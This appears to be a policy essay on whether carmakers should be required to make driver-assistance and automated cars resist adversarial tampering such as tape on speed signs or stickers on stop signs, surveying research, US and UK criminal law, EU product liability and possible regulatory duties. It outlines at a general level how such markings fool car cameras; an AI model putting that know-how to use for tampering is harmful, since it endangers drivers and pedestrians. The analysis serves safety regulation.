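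Some owners go further and add a different assistance system, such as one running comma.ai's openpilot. They can argue that the car is theirs and that the added system may be better than the original. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai and openpilot in September 2026, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11. An investigation is not a finding of a defect, and openpilot is an assistance system, not a defeat device. However, NHTSA is examining comma.ai, which supplies the added system and is in a better position than the carmaker to test and correct it.

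## Deciding whether makers should have to resist tampering

When a stranger alters a road sign with tape and a car misreads it, the driver and any pedestrian in front of the car face a risk they did not choose, unlike an owner who defeats the car's check for hands on the wheel. Existing rules do not make clear how far a carmaker must protect drivers and pedestrians from such tampering. Some researchers think makers should have a duty to do so, while others doubt that the attacks are realistic enough to justify one.

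### The case for a duty

Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), lawyers and computer scientists at the University of Washington, argue in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* that failing to anticipate tricking is as irresponsible as having poor security in general. Three of them had worked with Eykholt on the stop-sign stickers. Their argument is mainly about incentives. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, acts against companies whose products are too easy to break into. A company that faces no consequences when its product is too easy to trick has little reason to spend money on preventing that, even though the victim may suffer the same harm as from a break-in.

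Car buyers are unlikely to push makers to resist tampering, because they can compare prices and crash-test ratings but not how two cars respond to tape on a sign. A road authority can replace an altered sign once it learns of it, but the same cars will misread the next one. Only the carmaker and its suppliers can change how the car reads the sign or what it does with the reading.

Cars of the same model also share their weaknesses. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), co-author Ian Goodfellow points out that it matters for security whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. A marking that deceives one car should deceive most others with the same camera and software. Suppose 10,000 cars a day pass a taped sign, 1% of them are a vulnerable model, and a tenth of those have cruise control on.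 Ten cars a day, or about 300 a month, could then speed up because of the sign.

Somebody has to alter each sign by hand, while a remote hack can reach a whole fleet at once. A maker could therefore argue that the damage from altered signs stays local, and that is a good reason to give remote hacking priority. But an altered sign still endangers those who pass it, and anyone can copy a published method elsewhere.

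People may also fail to notice the tampering. A person may overlook the tape on McAfee's altered sign and still read 35. Near-infrared light is a clearer case because people can't see it. Road inspectors can't find and remove it, and a supervising driver gets no warning, so the protection has to come from the car.

### Gilmer and colleagues on realistic attackers

Gilmer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, wrote their paper to criticise research on defences, not to advise on car regulation. It nevertheless contains a well-developed argument for scepticism. In well over fifty papers on defences, they found much the same assumption: the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. They asked what real attacker would accept that limit, and sorted attackers by how much freedom they have:

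| What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a given input so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| Change a given input in any way that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Supply any input that looks genuine | Wearing a disguise that gets past both face recognition and guards |
| Supply any input that carries a certain content | Sending spam that still delivers its advertisement |
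| Supply anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A realistic model of an attacker must also specify what the attacker wants, what they know about the system and who moves first. A reactive defence is possible if the attack comes first, because developers can collect examples and train the system to resist them. A proactive defence has to withstand attacks that people design after the system is in use. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, makes a similar criticism, treating small-change attacks as tools for basic research and not as models of real security problems.

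Gilmer and colleagues then apply this approach to the stop sign. Someone who wants cars to crash at a junction does not need to be subtle. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers were conspicuous too, but designing them took much more effort and expertise than putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. Knocking the sign down also works against every model, in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. The designers of self-driving cars therefore have to make them cope with missing and false signs, even if there are never any attacks.

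### Why someone might still use tape

Altering a sign can cause errors that removing it cannot. If somebody removes a 35 mph sign, a car may keep to the previous limit or use the one on its map, but the missing sign would not make it accelerate towards 85. McAfee made a car do that with a strip of tape, a method anyone can copy, two years after Gilmer and colleagues' paper. In a later test, production cars recognised disguised pictures as traffic signs, which removing a sign could not cause either.

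An altered stop sign may stay in place for weeks because it mainly affects cars with a particular weakness, whereas a missing one endangers every driver, so somebody will probably report it soon. Calo and colleagues imagine the founder of a driverless-car company who suspends his own fleet and then defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant. A person with that aim would have good reason to alter a sign rather than remove it.

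For attacks that only hide a sign, Gilmer and colleagues' objection still holds. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign gains little by using a computer to design a sticker, and the San Francisco activists who wanted to stop robotaxis used traffic cones. Requiring cars to cope with a missing sign, whatever the reason, makes more sense than requiring them to resist one kind of sticker.

### Whether the driver is protection enough

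Tesla dismissed the false lane as a concern because a driver can always override Autopilot. This is the most natural argument against requiring makers of driver-assistance systems to resist tampering, and it is partly right. A driver who is watching the road can brake when the car speeds up for no reason and see a stop sign the camera missed.

Road-safety researchers reply that drivers pay less attention as the system does more, and NHTSA's records of Tesla drivers who braked too late or not at all support this. The records cover only crashes, so they exclude every driver who reacted in time, but they still show that some drivers fail to react even to an obstacle straight ahead.

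Tesla's argument relies on drivers supervising the system as they should, but a maker has to design for how drivers actually behave. The maker also profits from a system that feels reliable enough to trust. Supervision is therefore a reason to give makers a lighter duty for driver assistance than for automated driving, but not a reason to exempt them.

### Few attacks and limited money

No publicly confirmed crash has resulted from an outsider deceiving a driver-assistance system. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that making a classifier resist small adversarial changes is worthwhile if it makes the classifier worse at reading ordinary signs.

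Goodfellow suggests deciding this by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Suppose that a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by a and raises it on attacked inputs by b, and that a share q of all inputs are attacks. If every error does equal harm, the defence is worthwhile when:

q > a / (a + b)

In an example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended image classifier was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold would result if the defence lowered accuracy by one percentage point on ordinary images and raised it by 13 points on attacked ones. Attacks on the road are far rarer. If one sign in a million has been altered and a defence corrects half of the resulting errors, it can cause no more than one extra misreading in about two million genuine signs without increasing the total number of misreadings.

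A misreading caused by an attacker can do more harm than an ordinary one, though, because the attacker can choose a sign just before a sharp bend. If it does 100 times as much harm, the defence can cause up to one extra misreading per 20,000 genuine signs before it does more harm than good. A map check also does much better in this calculation, because it leaves the camera's accuracy unchanged.

Money spent on resisting tampering could also save lives elsewhere. If a requirement added $5 to the cost of each of 15 million new cars a year, it would cost $75 million a year. A regulator willing to spend $13 million to prevent one death would need the requirement to prevent about six deaths a year. At $100 per car, it would need to prevent about 115. With no confirmed attacks, nobody can show that even six people a year would die without the requirement. By comparison, NHTSA expects its emergency-braking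 standard to save at least 360 lives a year.

This argument is convincing against expensive protection that only works against attackers. It is much weaker against a limit on how much one sign reading can raise the car's speed, because such a limit costs little and also prevents harm from faded signs.

A maker could also propose to wait for real attacks and then send out a software update, which Gilmer and colleagues would call a reactive defence. That could work for a speed limit on the car's response, which is simple to change. But retraining and testing a perception model takes longer, some older cars cannot receive updates remotely, and any update would come too late for the first victims. A maker relying on updates should therefore have to show that it can detect attacks and deliver a remedy quickly.

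### Whether tricking a car is hacking

One alternative to a duty on makers is to rely on punishing people who tamper. Calo and colleagues examined whether altering a sign could count as hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, passed in 1986. The act covers almost any device with a microchip and some connection to interstate commerce. It punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages such a device without authorisation.

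In the example of the founder who defaces stop signs, a competitor's car misses a sign and somebody is injured. A prosecutor could argue that the altered sign transmitted information to the car. Courts have interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act broadly when public safety was at stake. In *United States v. Mitra*, for instance, the court counted a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system as a transmission.

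The founder's lawyer could answer that the founder bypassed no security measure, because a car's camera is supposed to take in whatever is in front of it. In *United States v. Kane*, a man had found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it pay out. The court did not treat this as hacking, since he had not circumvented any protection. Calo and colleagues also think it is a stretch to equate a small change in the visible world with a flood of messages that shuts down a server. They consider the two sides' arguments about equally strong.

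They also warn against settling the matter by reading the act broadly. If defacing a stop sign is hacking, wearing make-up to defeat facial recognition at an airport might be too, since both give a camera misleading input. It is also unclear whether someone who defaces a sign has attempted to hack every car that passes, including those with a human driver.

A broad reading could deter safety research too, because the act has no exemption for it. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop private companies from suing. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, but that case was about people who misuse access they already have, so it does not settle whether the act covers altering signs.

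Calo and colleagues want narrow criminal liability for hacking but strong incentives for makers, and they admit that these aims may conflict. They propose that the FTC treat inadequate resistance to *known* adversarial techniques as a separate unfair practice. A company could then be at fault for selling a car that is easily tricked, even if the person who tricks it is not a hacker. They do not specify how easily tricked a car must be for its maker to be at fault. Tape on a speed limit sign has been a known technique since 2020, but a newly computed sticker is an unknown example of a known type of attack.

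### Criminal law in Britain

British law depends less on how hacking is defined. In 2022, the Scottish Law Commission summarised its joint work with its counterpart for England and Wales, concluding that most conceivable forms of interference with automated vehicles were already crimes. In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to interfere with roads, vehicles or traffic equipment "intentionally and without lawful authority or reasonable cause" if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. In Scotland, prosecutors can use the common-law offence of culpable and reckless conduct.

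A strip of tape on a sign may not look dangerous to someone who has never heard of McAfee's test, but under section 22A a court also considers what the accused is shown to have known. Someone who copied the test after watching a video of it would have little excuse, while a teenager who only wanted to amuse human drivers might escape conviction.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds a more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove that the accused committed the section 22A offence, that this caused an authorised automated vehicle to commit a traffic infraction, and that the infraction killed or seriously injured another person. Speeding past a taped sign or failing to stop at a hidden one would easily count as infractions. If a false obstacle makes the car brake and another vehicle hits it from behind, prosecutors would have to show that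 the braking was itself an infraction.

The new offence was not yet in force in May 2026, does not extend to Scotland and does not cover driver assistance. If a Level 2 car kills someone after passing a taped sign, prosecutors in England and Wales have to rely on section 22A or manslaughter.

Another part of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* widens an older offence of tampering with a vehicle's brakes or "mechanism". That term now includes software, as well as equipment designed to let something other than a person in the vehicle control its motion. The change took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Putting tape over an automated car's camera should therefore count as tampering. The wording could also cover the camera of a lane-centring system, which steers the car, but it does not cover road signs.

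These laws matter, but they are a poor substitute for a duty on makers. Attackers are hard to catch, and a conviction neither compensates the victim nor makes other cars more resistant to tampering.

### Who pays when a stranger caused the deception

Product liability law can make a carmaker pay compensation even if somebody else deliberately caused the crash. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless.

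Suppose tape on a sign makes a car on cruise control accelerate, and the car hits a pedestrian. Under Article 7, the car is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with automatic emergency braking, the court must also consider any failure to prevent it. The car is not defective merely because a better one exists.

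Under Article 13, the maker's liability is not reduced when the damage was caused by both a defect and the act of a third party, such as the person who applied the tape. The recitals, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, give the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The 1985 directive already had a similar rule on third parties, so the main change is the explicit attention to software and cybersecurity.

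The rule helps the pedestrian only if there is a defect. The maker can still argue that nobody is entitled to expect a camera to read an altered sign correctly. The pedestrian can answer that people are at least entitled to expect a car not to speed up to 85 mph on a 35 mph road because of one sign. In the tape case, the pedestrian's argument seems stronger. If an optimised sticker hides a stop sign from the camera, the maker of a driver-assistance system can argue more convincingly that stopping was the driver's job.

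The scope of UN Regulation No. 155 can also affect who has to prove or disprove a defect. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage in question. If altered signs fall within the regulation, a maker that ignored them may have to disprove a defect. A court must also presume a defect if the claimant faces excessive technical difficulties in proving one but shows that it is likely. The maker can rebut either presumption.

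One defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A maker could hardly use this defence for the tape. For the sticker, it would have to argue that the relevant defect was the system's response to that particular pattern rather than a general weakness to stickers, which researchers have known about since 2017. A maker also cannot avoid liability on the ground that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was software within its control or the lack of an update needed for safety. This gives makers a financial reason to respond to newly published attacks.

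An injured person's own fault can reduce or remove their compensation. A driver who was reading messages when the car sped up may therefore receive less, and so may an owner who had fitted a defeat device. But the driver's inattention does not reduce the claim of a pedestrian who did nothing wrong.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Only Hungary had done so by June, Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported. The Irish government had not published a draft by 4 December, according to the law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

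The directive does not apply in Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs defective products. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation open until 14 January 2027, proposes to include software and AI systems and to let courts presume a defect when a claimant faces exceptional difficulty with evidence. The commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, so any change in the law is some way off.

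### Four possible duties

Liability leaves a court to decide after a crash what the maker should have done. Lawmakers could settle this in advance by choosing between four duties, which differ in how they would treat the taped speed limit sign and an optimised sticker on a stop sign. For a supervised car, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Duty on the maker | Taped speed limit sign | Optimised sticker on a stop sign |
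|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond ordinary safety | Protected only if measures against worn signs also help | The driver has to stop |
| The car must not be fooled by what would not fool an attentive driver | Breach, if drivers would still keep to about 35 mph | Breach |
| The car must degrade safely when deceived | The car must not speed up because of the sign alone | The car must limit the harm if it has other evidence of the sign |
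| The car must pass set attack tests | Easy to test | Result depends heavily on the sticker chosen |

Even without a duty to resist tampering, makers have to consider faded, dirty and missing signs as part of ordinary safety. If they check sign readings against a map for that reason, the check would also protect against tape on signs. But a maker could decide from accident statistics that misread signs are too rare to need such a check. Those statistics do not account for someone deliberately tampering with a sign where a misreading would be most dangerous.

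Comparing the car with an attentive driver is intuitive, and it also answers Gilmer and colleagues' point about cruder vandalism. If somebody has knocked down a stop sign, a driver who does not know the junction may miss it too, so the maker is not at fault. But the maker is responsible if the car is fooled by an infrared pattern that humans cannot see. Testers could briefly show altered signs to, say, 100 drivers, and require the car to read correctly any sign that at least 95 of them read correctly.

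If testers compare only how the system and human drivers read the taped sign, the maker could defend itself by showing that many drivers also read 85. That defence fails if testers compare the driving, because an attentive driver would see that the road was unsuitable for that speed. For the sticker, the duty is clear because people still recognise the stop sign, but it is very hard to meet because no maker can guarantee that its camera will resist every sticker someone might compute. Lawmakers would have to allow some failures and decide how many.

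A duty to degrade safely would require makers to limit the harm from a misread sign rather than prevent the misreading. If tape alters a speed-limit sign, it is enough for the car to require the driver's confirmation before exceeding the mapped limit, which also protects against misreading a rusted sign. Many driver-assistance systems do not stop for stop signs, so hiding one does not change what the driver has to do. A system that does stop for them could warn the driver when it does not detect a stop sign that is on the map. Without map data, the car may have no evidence of tampering, and this duty cannot help.

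Fixed tests are the easiest to enforce, but makers can prepare for them. A fixed list of stickers means that the attacker moves first, in Gilmer and colleagues' sense, so developers can train on those stickers without making the car much better at resisting others. An authority could avoid this by choosing the markings after the maker submits its software. To test optimised stickers, the testers would also need access to the model. Gilmer and colleagues suggest a check on such tests. If a system appears to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one, the testers have probably not found the best attack.

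For driver assistance, the duty to degrade safely looks like the best choice. It gives real protection against the tape, costs little and also helps with ordinary failures. A few tests with cheap, published manipulations could confirm that it works. Requiring resistance to every optimised sticker is harder to justify while a driver is supervising and transfer attacks usually fail on production cars. Requiring it is easier to justify for a model that has failed such a test, because its maker then knows of the weakness.

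### When nobody supervises

In an automated car, nobody may be ready to brake for a pedestrian or notice a stop sign the system has missed. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in charge of an authorised automated vehicle is therefore not liable for the way it drives itself. A 2018 law makes the insurer compensate victims, and the insurer can then claim from anyone else who is liable, including the maker.

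"Ordinary safety" therefore requires more of an automated car, but how much more depends on the standard. In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered three: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some of those they consulted thought all three were too low.

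A standard based on the average would do little about tampering. If a fleet had 20% fewer crashes than human drivers, a few crashes caused by stickers would barely change the total, so the maker could leave the weakness unfixed. A standard based on a competent and careful driver is stricter if the authority applies it to particular situations, because such a driver would stop at a stop sign with stickers on it.

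A reasonable minimum for both examples is then that an automated car should not be fooled by tampering that would not fool an attentive driver. The maker cannot blame a supervisor for failing to correct the car, and passengers have no practical way to protect themselves. The car should keep to 35 mph past the taped sign and stop at the stop sign with stickers on it, although an authority would still have to decide how much evidence to require.

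Safe degradation is still necessary but harder. With no driver to confirm a higher speed limit, the car has to stay at the lower one until another source supports the change. At a junction where its map shows a stop sign, it should be ready to stop even if its camera detects none. At an unmapped junction, it has to watch for crossing traffic, as it would if the sign had blown down. Stopping whenever something looks wrong would be a poor solution, because anyone with a traffic cone or a roll of tape could then block the road.

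For automated cars, it is also easier to justify tests against optimised stickers, including tests by people who know the model and the defence. These tests cost more, but an error that a driver might have corrected can lead directly to a crash in an automated car. Some of the protection that makers develop for automated cars would cost little to add to supervised cars that use the same software.
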